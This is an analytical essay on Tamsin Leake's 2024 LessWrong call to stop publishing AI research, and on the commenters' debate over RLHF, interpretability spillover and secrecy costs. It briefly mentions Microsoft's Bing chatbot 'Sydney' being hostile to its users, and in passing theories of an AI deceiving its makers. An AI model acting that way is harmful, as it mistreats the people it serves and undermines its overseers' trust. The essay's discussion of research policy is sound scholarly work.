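# Tamsin Leake's 2024 call to stop publishing AI research, safety work included

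## What Leake's post asks for, and the argument behind it

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* is a short essay that Tamsin Leake, an AI safety researcher, posted on 2 May 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where people worried about advanced AI have long debated. Leake asks those people to stop publishing their research and ideas about AI, including their work on safety. Leake argues that almost any publication about AI helps those racing to build a superintelligence more than it helps the much smaller group trying to build a safe one. The essay drew 61 comments, many of them critical.

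Leake divides the field into alignment and capabilities. Alignment is the work of building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that pursues the goals it should. Capabilities is the work of building any superintelligence, whatever its goals. Both definitions are narrower than ordinary usage, in which alignment research includes a good deal of work on present-day chatbots. Leake therefore counts much of what its practitioners call alignment research as capabilities.

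The essay also relies on the word "exfohazard", meaning information that does harm when others learn it, whether or not it harms the person who knows it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the word, adapting a commenter's "outfohazard". He wanted to reserve the older "infohazard" for information a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel. He needed another word for information like the DNA sequence of smallpox, which doesn't harm the people who read it but which society would rather nobody had.

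In 2024 Leake was head of research at Orthogonal, a European non-profit that Leake had co-founded. It works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Leake planned from the start to be cautious about publishing. The 2023 announcement of Orthogonal said that work would by default be shown to outsiders in unlisted posts, which only people with the link can find. It cited as a precedent the policy of Conjecture, an AI safety company that labels each internal project secret, private or public and shares the secret ones only with selected individuals. Before 2024 Leake had also written, in *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, that sending unlisted posts to trusted readers one at a time was a nuisance, and had wished for a platform where authors could choose who reads each post.

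In 2024 Leake went further than any of this, asking that alignment researchers who trust one another share AI ideas, insights and research results only in private, and that people without such a circle keep their ideas to themselves. In public, Leake wants LessWrong to teach rationality, the skills of clear thinking and good judgement. Those skills could in principle also help someone build a superintelligence, but Leake expects them to show that person first why building it is a bad idea. Leake also welcomes posts that persuade capabilities researchers that they are doing capabilities research and that their plans for keeping the result safe will fail. Leake does not want research published on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Leake's main example is that OpenAI would use interpretability insights to move faster.

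### The argument, premise by premise

Leake's reasoning runs through the essay in no strict order. It comes down to six premises:

1. What counts is which side finishes first. Fast progress on alignment is worthless if somebody builds an unaligned superintelligence sooner.
2. An aligned superintelligence is harder to build than just any superintelligence.
3. Capabilities research has many more people and far more money.
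4. Every alignment design is a few changes away from an unaligned one, and no design fails harmlessly when its builders make a mistake. Hardly any research therefore helps alignment alone.
5. Alignment researchers need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do.
6. Alignment needs more serial time: its steps must follow one another, so extra people cannot shorten it much.

Leake concludes that most AI publications hasten unaligned superintelligence more than they help alignment, and that authors should withhold them.

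To illustrate the first premise, suppose a paper saves alignment researchers *a* months and capabilities researchers *c* months. Alignment's lead over capabilities, which may well be negative, changes by *a* − *c*. If *a* is two and *c* is three, both fields speed up but the world is a month worse off. Leake therefore tells authors to ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, not merely whether it helps alignment. Leake also pictured a race between two projects in another post, dismissing the idea that power, economics and politics settle the future and claiming that almost everything depends on which of two engineering problems people solve.

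Leake's argument fails without the premise that alignment and capabilities are in a race. If progress on alignment were good in itself, a paper that saved alignment researchers two months would be worth publishing no matter how much it helped anyone else. The argument also depends on the fragility of alignment designs, or at least on the spillover that Leake infers from it. If a line of work had no spillover (*c* = 0), the size and wealth of the capabilities field would not be a reason to hide it.

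But the race and the spillover together show only that *c* is above zero. The conclusion requires *c* to be larger than *a*, and for that Leake relies on the remaining premises, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. Numbers alone are weak support, because a large field has more readers who can use a paper but also produces more ideas of its own, so each extra idea matters less to it. Leake argues only that *if* a focus on alignment goes together with greater rationality, alignment researchers are more likely to have already worked out what they need. Leake calls this a relative claim and does not suggest that they have everything they need, but the essay contains no evidence for the correlation. The difficulty of alignment raises the stakes, and Leake derives the need for serial time from it, but a hard problem can gain more from a given paper than an easy one does.

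One commenter thought the argument also required safety researchers to have unusually good ideas, better than those of capabilities researchers at the leading companies. Leake replied that reasonably good ideas would be enough. That is right about the direction of the effect, since publishing an ordinary idea can still help capabilities research more than safety research. But how much researchers would achieve by not publishing does depend on the quality of their ideas.

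The argument rests on an estimate that publications which favour alignment are very rare. Leake offers this as a personal judgement and gives no worked case in which a published alignment result did more for capabilities than for alignment. The case for a near-total ban also depends on a claim in the essay's opening lines, that authors find it hard to know when an idea will make things better. If authors could reliably tell the helpful papers from the harmful ones, they could publish only the helpful ones.

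Leake's comments elsewhere help explain the estimate that publishing interpretability research, which some regard as central to alignment, helps the other side more. Leake doubts that present-day AI systems reveal much about what a powerful optimiser would be like, and expects such an optimiser to act before anyone has had time to study its insides. If so, *a* is close to nothing for most prosaic research (alignment work on present-day machine-learning systems), and even a small *c* outweighs it. Leake is also not reassured by AI that reliably does what its user wants, since the user may want help in building something worse: "A benign superassistant is one query away from outputting world-ending code." In the essay, Leake therefore objects particularly to work that makes AI more understandable or helpful, since a helpful AI will help anyone, and more people are trying to build any superintelligence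 than an aligned one.

A reader who expects future systems to resemble present ones, and thinks learning to inspect and steer today's models is practice for those systems, will estimate *a* to be much higher. That reader can accept the claims about the race, the fragility of alignment designs and the imbalance of money and still reject the conclusion.

### Objections that Leake answers in advance

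Leake replies to six objections in the essay. The first is that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. Leake thinks it is not far off, but adds that the timing doesn't matter, because helping the wrong side is bad however long the race lasts. Given the test Leake applies, this is mostly right. But if the race lasted several decades, withholding research would achieve less, because other people would probably rediscover most of what one author had withheld.

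Leake argues that ideas can be public to different degrees. People know of many ideas that they rarely think about, so a post that draws attention to one can do harm even if every reader had met it before. To those who reply that the ship has sailed, Leake answers that it has usually sailed only part of the way, and that if it has "85% sailed" nobody should push it to 87%. This is a good reply to people who treat any published paper as common knowledge, because researchers have limited attention and hardly any of them spend it on the ideas that would help them most.

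Leake extends the argument to the concept of AI itself, calling it an exfohazard in many contexts on the grounds that it would be better if people thought about AI a bit less. Leake has applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, whose main fault, in Leake's view, was turning its language models into a product and setting off a public frenzy, more than building them. Had the company kept the models internal, Leake thinks, there would have been more time to solve alignment. Leake guesses that some people who see impressive AI conclude that they should be afraid of it, and others that they should build some. Leake believes, with an explicit "not sure!", that the second reaction does more damage than the first does good, since a single sufficiently capable builder is enough to kill everyone. This belief is in tension with the kind of public writing that the essay encourages, because readers of a post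 meant to convince capabilities researchers that their work endangers the world also learn from it that the work is powerful.

Leake makes almost the same point against authors who label their ideas as dangerous. A warning label still shows people where the power lies.

Then there is the author who says that one modest paper will not affect much. Leake's answer is that direction matters and size hardly does. The probability of catastrophe depends on many small contributions, so each person can do their part by not adding to it, and Leake promises to go on steering capabilities researchers away from useful concepts however slight the effect. Leake also denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly whatever others do. A researcher who keeps quiet lowers the chance of disaster for everyone, that researcher included,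 even if nobody else joins in. (Leake expects a further reward for restraint, from bargains with the aligned superintelligences of worlds that survive. The idea comes from logical decision theory, an account of choice for agents that can predict one another, and the case for silence does not depend on it.)

This is partly right, but the direction of an effect is hardest to know when the effect is small. A paper that shortens capabilities work by a year is easy to recognise, but when a paper might save a few people on each side an afternoon, *a* − *c* is about as likely to be negative as positive, and "is this the right direction?" has no clear answer. Leake relies on the general presumption that publications about AI favour capabilities, which is the estimate in dispute.

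The last two objections are practical. Asked where people should share research privately, Leake concedes that no infrastructure for it exists, and suggests that anyone who finds it hard to stay silent stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game. Asked how anyone will solve alignment if nobody publishes, Leake grants that it would be harder but not impossible, and appeals to "dignity", which Leake has elsewhere explained as having a positive impact. Leake thinks the current situation, in which people casually post interpretability and other prosaic research, is worse. Leake is thus betting that silence would slow capabilities more than alignment.

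### The milder account in the comments

In the comments, Leake defended a less drastic position. One commenter read the essay as a reminder not to publish things that help capabilities more than alignment, called that perfectly reasonable, and hoped Leake didn't mean that people should stay silent whenever they were unsure. The commenter argued that people should publish anything that helps alignment more in expectation, and that merely not having hastened the end is no consolation if it comes anyway. Leake agreed, and explained that the essay was meant to make people weigh the decision at all, since many publish by default, and to suggest that those who do weigh it tend to overestimate the benefits of publishing.

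Another commenter asked which kinds of alignment research were good to publish, and Leake had a list. Research on what to point an AI at, which the field calls outer alignment, tends to be fine. Research on how to make the AI actually pursue that target, called inner alignment, is the more dangerous kind. Leake named these areas:

- quantilizers, AI designs that pick at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the one that scores highest, which may be extreme;
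- corrigibility, the property of letting people correct the system or shut it down;
- decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational;
- embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about;
- indirect normativity, which gives an AI a procedure for finding the right values in place of a list of them;
- infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice for agents that cannot describe the world exactly and so plan for the worst case among many possibilities;
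- QACI, the "question-answer counterfactual interval", which is Leake's own proposal.

QACI illustrates why such work might be safe to publish. As Leake describes it, the designers give a competent and honourable person a very long secret key, and the person writes a reply of fixed length. The AI must then estimate what that person would have written if the key had been replaced with a question. The person can pass further questions to other imagined versions of themselves, for as many rounds as the problem takes. Because this all happens inside a hypothetical, no rival company can finish first while they deliberate. The process produces a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and the AI takes the action with the best expected score, allowing for its uncertainty about the person. Leake insists on expressing all of this in mathematics because a superintelligence could interpret an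 informal goal in whichever way made its job easiest. Nobody could compute such a function directly, and it seems to have little use for a company selling chatbots.

Some of the work Leake exempts might still advance capabilities. Pi Rogers, who had offered moral philosophy as an example of work that is useless to capabilities, thought embedded agency might be harmful, because a working implementation would be very useful for inner alignment. Corrigibility raises a similar doubt, since customers will pay for an AI that accepts correction. Part of Orthogonal's own programme does too. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023), which Leake posted under the username carado, proposes writing down a formal goal that would lead to good worlds, then designing an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. The first step is outer alignment of the sort Leake exempts, but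 the AI design would presumably be useful to anyone with a goal to put in. Leake conceded that parts of the list could backfire, as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers) had done in Leake's view.

The list is hard to reconcile with the essay, which opens by calling "basically all" ideas about AI potentially exfohazardous and ends by telling readers to post nothing if they cannot post something better. Ideas about AI include decision theory for AI agents. Leake's own conduct fits the comments better than the essay, since Orthogonal had published its plan and a mathematical version of QACI. The exemptions also cover much of Leake's own field, so the policy mainly burdens other people. That need not be self-serving, because a person who believed the argument would have good reason to choose agent foundations in the first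 place.

The essay's premises support the milder version better. They give an author reason to compare a paper's effects on safety and capabilities and to be suspicious of publishing at first, but they allow for publishing work whose benefit to capabilities is negligible. Leake never softened the verdict on interpretability and other prosaic research. For that work, whether to publish depends on how much it has helped the companies building more powerful AI.

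## Did published safety work speed up AI? The dispute over RLHF and interpretability

RLHF is the usual example of alignment research that helped the companies building more powerful AI. After its first round of training, a language model only predicts how a text continues, so it may answer a question with more questions. To get useful answers, developers ask people to rate or compare the model's outputs, then train a second model to predict those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. The trained model does more of what its users ask, so more people will pay for it. A commenter under Leake's essay credited RLHF with letting OpenAI turn its "weird text predictors" into a useful product.

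### What RLHF added

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defends the work at length in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), where he explains why he worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected this to run into trouble where people could not tell good actions from bad, and hoped to fix that with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. RLHF was the first step towards those methods, which also learn from costly human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training impractical.

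Christiano doubts that this step did much harm. He thinks imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, works nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as models improved. He guesses that his work at OpenAI, on RLHF and early language models, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. Commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. In a comment on Leake's essay, he repeated the general point that companies can make fortunes from more capable AI while bearing almost none of the risk, so research that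 makes AI more profitable attracts investment.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chat assistant that anyone could use, whereas OpenAI had aimed its earlier models at developers. He added that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

The disagreement shrank once they both gave numbers. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment is. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four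 to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF must be far lower.

The evidence on whether imitation could have replaced RLHF is messy. OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest gains. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than the older model, but others pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data. Habryka later cited "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was often hostile to its users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced a chatbot that Habryka considered commercially unviable.

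If Habryka is right that RLHF sped up AI by a month or two, that is a lot for one method, but it is little evidence that publishing the method did so. Christiano's team worked at OpenAI, which would have had RLHF even if the team had published nothing. By Habryka's account, the only other company with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The first results had been public since 2017, so five years of publication had apparently done less to spread the method than ChatGPT's success did.

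RLHF also did less for alignment than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on a small version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. He calls this the most compelling argument that RLHF didn't have much impact.

Christiano also argues that faster progress now means slower progress later, because some of what drives AI, such as better chips, takes time anyway. In his example, making AI look a year more advanced today brings powerful AI forward by only half a year. If time shortly before powerful AI arrives is worth twice as much to safety researchers as time now, the two effects cancel out. He still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful. Critics answered that small early gains compound, and drew a curve on which one such gain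 brought disaster much closer. A commenter pointed out that the supposedly small gain on their curve equaled a third to a half of all the time remaining.

Another commenter in Leake's thread denied that RLHF had helped capabilities at all, since it makes models worse at some things, such as chess. But a model can get worse at chess and still sell better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models' general capabilities scores, based on twelve benchmarks, with their scores on two common measures of how well models satisfy people. The correlations were 78.7% and 62.1%, while the average correlation between capabilities benchmarks is 67.5%. A company can thus improve its "alignment" scores just by training a larger model.

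This supports Leake's complaint that much work labelled alignment is really capabilities, but it doesn't show that alignment research made any model more capable. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would track capabilities, which fits Leake's claim that authors can't easily tell what their work will do. But they also cite methods that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable, a kind of work Leake thinks is very rare.

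### Interpretability

There are few known cases of interpretability research, Leake's own example, contributing to capabilities work. The best documented involves induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Two capabilities papers cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. Safety researchers also worried about H3, a new language model design that seemed to draw partly on interpretability research. Commenters on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thought H3 should change few minds, since building extra structure into neural networks has almost never helped in the long run.

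*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes a bolder claim. It credits the study of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on, with "numerous fundamental improvements". But it counts informal analysis, guided partly by intuition, as interpretability. Capabilities researchers do a lot of this analysis for their own purposes, and would continue even if all safety researchers stopped publishing.

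There is little evidence that interpretability has helped capabilities, but Leake's side can reasonably reply that it may not be good enough yet to help anyone much. One interpretability researcher guessed that detecting deception properly would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2. Anybody who understood them that well could probably build much better ones. But interpretability that good would also help alignment far more than today's does, so its success would increase both of the things Leake compares, the benefit to alignment and the benefit to capabilities. Some techniques are safer to publish because they make a model easier to understand but worse at its job.

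### Whether ideas are what capabilities researchers lack

The commenter leogao thought Leake was badly underestimating how hard it is to come up with an idea that helps capabilities. Most machine-learning papers make no real progress, leogao argued, and researchers have learned to ignore ideas that come without strong evidence or a famous name. Everyone is busy promoting their own plan for building general AI, but they don't know which ideas are correct.

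Another commenter agreed, saying that several techniques that became standard worked for reasons other than those their inventors gave, while brilliant work on Bayesian neural networks turned out to be nearly useless. As an exception, the commenter thought that anyone with a simple, tested trick that improves training should reconsider publishing it, but added that people doing safety research hardly ever find and test one by accident.

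The argument leogao makes applies better to loose ideas than to finished research, because a safety paper usually reports experiments and so gives readers evidence along with the idea. With RLHF, for example, researchers already knew of the idea of training AI on human judgements, but most doubted that it was practical until OpenAI's team showed that it was.

LawrenceC, another commenter, thought the disagreement depended on three questions, starting with how much real alignment work anyone is doing. LawrenceC said that if what people call alignment research is useless, or is really capabilities research, they should stop both doing and publishing it, and wanted Leake to argue for that openly.

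LawrenceC said that very few capabilities insights, if any, had come out of alignment work, and he asked for examples. He expected the objection that naming them would spread them, but thought a few clear cases would persuade enough authors to hold back from publishing to justify naming them, or that a trusted third party could check them in private. One commenter on Leake's side declined to give any, saying it would defeat the purpose. A better defence of Leake's position is that a single idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could outweigh hundreds of harmless papers. LawrenceC replied that Leake would still need to explain why safety research would produce such an idea. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the transformer came from ordinary natural language processing researchers at Google.

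LawrenceC's last question was how much insight matters compared with experiment. Capabilities researchers can try a change and see whether the model's errors fall. Nobody has a comparable test for a theory of how an AI might deceive its makers, so alignment researchers probably need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do, the reverse of what Leake assumes.

Another complaint was that Leake tolerates no help to capabilities. One commenter wrote that if the acceptable amount is zero, nobody may discuss AI in a group. A second asked whether Judea Pearl, Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have kept quiet too. Leake forbids only *net* help to capabilities but thinks almost no paper passes that test, so the effect on most authors is much the same.

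### How much spillover would justify silence

One commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, assumed that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and that both are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities research would then grow by only about 10%. If they stopped publishing instead, safety research might slow by 50%. On these numbers, not publishing looks like a bad tradeoff unless safety work helps capabilities more than capabilities work does.

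Christiano has a similar model, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* sets out. It uses two further quantities:

- *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities as a by-product, as a share of what they would add by working on capabilities directly. Christiano guesses 10%.
- *C* is how many times worse a month of faster capabilities is than a month of faster safety research is good. Christiano guesses 10.

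The two models can be combined, purely as an illustration. Open safety research speeds up capabilities by 0.1 × *B*. Suppose that silence prevents all of this speedup. At Christiano's *B*, a year of silence would then delay capabilities by about 0.12 months, or less than four days, and lose six months of safety progress. Silence is the better choice only if *C* × 0.1 × *B* is greater than 0.5, so *C* would have to exceed 50 at Christiano's *B*.

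| *B* | *C* needed if silence slows safety by 50% | *C* needed if it slows safety by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 200 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 |
| 100% | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Christiano guessed that *C* was 10, which is far too low to justify not publishing at his own value of *B*. But he thought that many people in the safety community would put *B* nearer 100%, and at that level a *C* of 10 is high enough. Leake's side can therefore make its case without unusual assumptions about *C*, but only if safety researchers help capabilities about half as much by accident as they would on purpose. Work on RLHF may have helped that much. Greenblatt doubted even this example, and thought that safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by working on capabilities directly.

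Averages also hide the differences between papers. *The Security Mindset* adapts the model to a single publication by asking, among other things, how many readers would use it for safety and how many for capabilities. A paper on agent foundations should do well on that test. But the essay's author conceded in it that real numbers are almost impossible to find, and later endorsed the essay less strongly.

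If all that matters is whether alignment or capabilities finishes first, *C* is exactly 1, because a month gained by capabilities cancels a month gained by alignment. At *C* = 1, not publishing is much worse than publishing unless *B* is above 500%. Leake's argument therefore needs the premise about serial time, for which Nate Soares of MIRI had offered a toy model in 2022. In this model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at once, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if all 900 years of the parallel work get done in exchange.

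In that situation *C* is enormous. More parallel work is worth almost nothing, since it would be finished in time anyway, while two years of calendar time decide whether alignment is solved before AI arrives. But this result depends on when AI arrives. If AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, alignment would fail even without the loss. Christiano also rejected the premise that alignment is mostly serial and capabilities mostly parallel, and said that Soares had given no evidence for it.

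The toy model can also count against silence. At a *B* of 10%, silence would slow capabilities by about 1%, delaying AI from 26 years away to about 26.3. If silence also slowed serial research by 10%, the 25 years of it would take almost 28, and alignment would fail. Soares compares serial research to Einstein's work on general relativity, which suggests someone thinking alone for years. But he also expects new generations to grow up with half-right theories and replace them, which would require earlier researchers to share those theories.

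### Where capability gains come from now

In 2024 one commenter in Leake's thread said that a shortage of ideas was not the main thing holding capabilities back. That claim is harder to defend now. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the efficiency of algorithms has been improving faster than earlier estimates, though at a rate broadly consistent with them. If ideas matter this much, publishing one could do more harm than the commenters assumed.

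But those figures don't show where the ideas came from. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* describes how companies found ways to scale up reinforcement learning that improve their models with a fraction of the usual training compute. Companies made these advances themselves while trying to improve capabilities. Published interpretability research may have helped a little, but this explanation of the faster progress doesn't depend on it.

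RLHF more plausibly contributed to reasoning models. OpenAI's safety researchers had to build a lot of infrastructure to use it on language models, and reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. If that experience made reasoning models arrive sooner, RLHF advanced capabilities more than the estimates from early 2023 suggested. Here too, colleagues at OpenAI would have shared much of what they learned even if no one had published.

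AI agents that can write and run experiments weaken leogao's objection, because a company can now test published ideas that it would once have ignored. They also weaken Leake's point about attention, since an agent can find a paper that nobody has drawn attention to. But agents can also produce ideas, which makes any one author's silence less effective. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that agents speed up engineering by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because experiments also need computing power. As long as companies have more ideas than they can test, one more from a safety paper will usually add little.

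## What silence would cost newcomers and collaborators

Whether silence is worth it depends heavily on how much it would slow safety research, and Greenblatt's 50% figure was only an assumption. Other commenters on Leake's essay gave reasons to expect a large slowdown. They thought fewer people would manage to join the field and those already in it would think less well.

### Joining the field

A commenter called esme asked how anyone could become known as a researcher without contributing in public. Leake's essay has no answer to this. People mostly earn a place in a trusted circle by showing others good work, so newcomers who kept their work private could get in only through credentials or personal contacts.

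Training programmes could help by reading applicants' unpublished work. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to one of them, MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about 20-fold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The field therefore has plenty of people who want to join, and could lose some of them without shrinking. But it probably has too few experienced people to assess them all, whereas anybody can assess newcomers who publish.

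*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) argues that a field can't tell in advance who will matter to it. Beren favoured secrecy when he joined the alignment community but turned against it after seeing it in practice. He points out that Einstein, a patent clerk, would have discovered nothing if physicists had circulated their theories only among professors at a few elite universities. He also imagines that the machine-learning experts of 2012, the year of the image-recognition network AlexNet, had kept every later advance to themselves. Almost nobody who has contributed since could then have entered the field. Leake might well wish those experts had kept their work secret, but only alignment researchers would follow Leake's advice, so only their field would lose recruits.

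Another commenter, apparently the safety researcher Erik Jenner, worried that safety researchers would find it much harder to win over academics if they published nothing. As far as he could tell, academics' support had been important for policy. He also thought that extra time before powerful AI arrives is useful only if people use it well. Without published research, most of that work would have to be on policy, and he noted that visible advances in AI had been one of the main things making policy progress possible. He wasn't sure that academia was decisive, since it would matter less to him if he thought current safety research was unhelpful.

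Papers may also attract academics by making the problems clearer. *The role of academia in AI safety* suggests that the vagueness of safety problems keeps away excellent researchers who already believe the problems are important, and that writing for peer review forces authors to be concrete. Insularity was one of the more common mistakes that interviewees named in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). They didn't agree on much, though, and another common answer, closer to Leake's complaint, was that the movement had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies.

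### A newcomer who changed their mind

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, the 2023 post that borrowed Christiano's estimates, was written by a newcomer to alignment who had something to publish. The newcomer distrusted the excuses that came to mind, such as being so new that the work was "not going to have any real impact anyway". The post observed that people get excited about an idea while developing it, then tell themselves when it is time to publish that it probably isn't much good. It urged researchers to imagine the worst use of their ideas and to think carefully about whom to show them to.

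Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the excuse Leake distrusted was correct. He said beginners' work is very likely to be wrong, and that they improve by being wrong repeatedly. He added that newcomers wildly overestimate the harm of publishing, which makes them anxious and more likely to leave the field. A second commenter agreed, despite worrying a good deal that the alignment field had sped up AI. That worry was about people who had worked in the field for years and made headway on the larger problems of building general AI.

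The author answered that the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. Wrongly thinking that your research is great does no harm, but wrongly thinking it is safe to publish can have irreversible consequences. A quick estimate using Christiano's model would take a few minutes and tell a beginner whether to consult someone more experienced, as the author had decided to do. Nanda didn't think it was so easy, because the model requires judging indirect effects, which he struggled to do for his own work. Asking permission is also stressful, and he would publish fewer blog posts if he had to check each one with Chris Olah, a leading figure in interpretability. Almost any internet comment is irreversible, so the author also needed to show that the harm was likely to be large.

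By then the author accepted this about speeding up capabilities, but not about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. A technique that only partly aligned an AI might prevent extinction but leave people in a terrible state. The author later added a note to the top of the post agreeing with Nanda, while still opposing the publication of research that blatantly advances capabilities. But the author had been too new to judge how dangerous a piece of research was, and thought that being "hellbent" on never helping capabilities, even indirectly, had slowed their own progress.

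This is one person's account of their own progress, and nobody can know how they would have done with less caution. People who left the field out of anxiety are unlikely to return to add notes to their posts, and people who were happy they kept quiet have little reason to write about it. Nanda said he had seen many newcomers become paralysed, but gave no numbers. The case does show that the harm he described can happen to someone who takes the argument for caution seriously.

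It also shows a benefit that Leake's comparison leaves out. A beginner's first paper will probably do almost nothing for alignment or capabilities, so *a* − *c* is close to zero. But writing it and getting criticism trains the author, who may do important work later. If the second commenter was right about who is most likely to speed up AI, Leake's policy also burdens the wrong people. Established researchers could keep sharing ideas with one another, while beginners, whose ideas are the least dangerous, would have to stop.

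### Thinking and criticism

The first commenter under Leake's essay argued that people can't think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". The commenter had recently studied the basics of deep learning and written a couple of posts about it, and thought this would help both them and their readers make better decisions. Someone who sided with Leake replied that the posts were a great example of writing that does more harm than good, and advised the commenter to keep working but discuss the work only in private messages.

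Leogao was more worried about fear. Discussion suffers when people are scared to say things, and it is worse if they become scared to think about capabilities at all, because understanding how the best capabilities researchers expect to build general AI is very useful for alignment.

LawrenceC's point about the need for outside criticism fits Beren's experience. People often told Beren that they had an idea too dangerous to share. When he eventually heard it, it had sometimes been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. They hadn't checked because they saw no point in searching the literature for an idea they didn't mean to pursue. Claiming to have a dangerous secret also raises a person's status, and nobody can disprove the claim without hearing the secret.

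Beren would keep an idea secret only if it were little known, it had no use for safety, and there were strong evidence that it works on real systems at scale and advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a major machine-learning conference. This standard is hard to apply because a safety researcher would have to do capabilities work to get that evidence. Most would never try, so in practice the standard permits publishing nearly everything. That is fine if he is right that most such ideas fail, but it would also permit publishing the rare one that works.

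If AI researchers stop publishing, newcomers could face a problem already seen in biosecurity. Effective altruists who work on preventing pandemics discuss much less in public than alignment researchers do, and *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes junior people deferring to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons. Secrecy may not be the only cause, since staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder, also had very little time to explain their thinking.

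The fullest case against holding back is a 2023 essay, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. Its author distinguishes "individual withdrawal", in which worried people hold back on their own, from laws that slow everyone down and agreements between companies. The author argues that withdrawal can't stop AI while most researchers are unworried; it can only slow AI a little, while the people building the most advanced systems see less alignment research. The author also argues that nobody can work out how to align a general intelligence without learning something about how to build one, so a researcher who avoids everything useful to capabilities will avoid any approach that might have worked.

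Leake starts from much the same premise as the essay, that hardly any research helps only alignment, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Leake and the essay's author differ mainly over how hard alignment is. The essay's author doesn't expect it to be very hard, thinks it will look much like ordinary AI research, and is glad that the leading companies take the risk seriously. Someone who believes all that has little reason to make sacrifices for a delay.

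Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed that many of these costs were real but wanted people to judge each case separately. He thought researchers should clearly keep private any idea that, if true, is important and that others are bound to discover on the way to general AI. They can keep thinking about it privately, then discuss it freely once somebody else publishes it. The essay's author replied that most people would do more good if they stopped considering timelines altogether. Byrnes called that a really bad plan, because some actions shorten timelines a lot for a tiny benefit, and people who refuse to consider timelines won't notice which ones.

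Byrnes finds it stressful to decide case by case what to publish, and wrote, "I never know (and never will know) if I'm making the right decisions". A researcher who wrongly keeps something secret rarely finds out, so years of practice may not improve anyone's judgement. Deciding case by case still seems better than Leake's near-total ban, since even an unreliable judge will recognise some work as clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

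### The quarrel over "dignity"

Leake had defended silence by appealing to dignity, but the first commenter called the proposal undignified. Another commenter, Daniel, cited the same Yudkowsky post that Leake had in mind and drew the opposite lesson. He wrote that the dignified thing was to think and talk about the problem, and that it would be undignified to stop discussing alignment publicly for fear that some idea might reach OpenAI and speed it up slightly.

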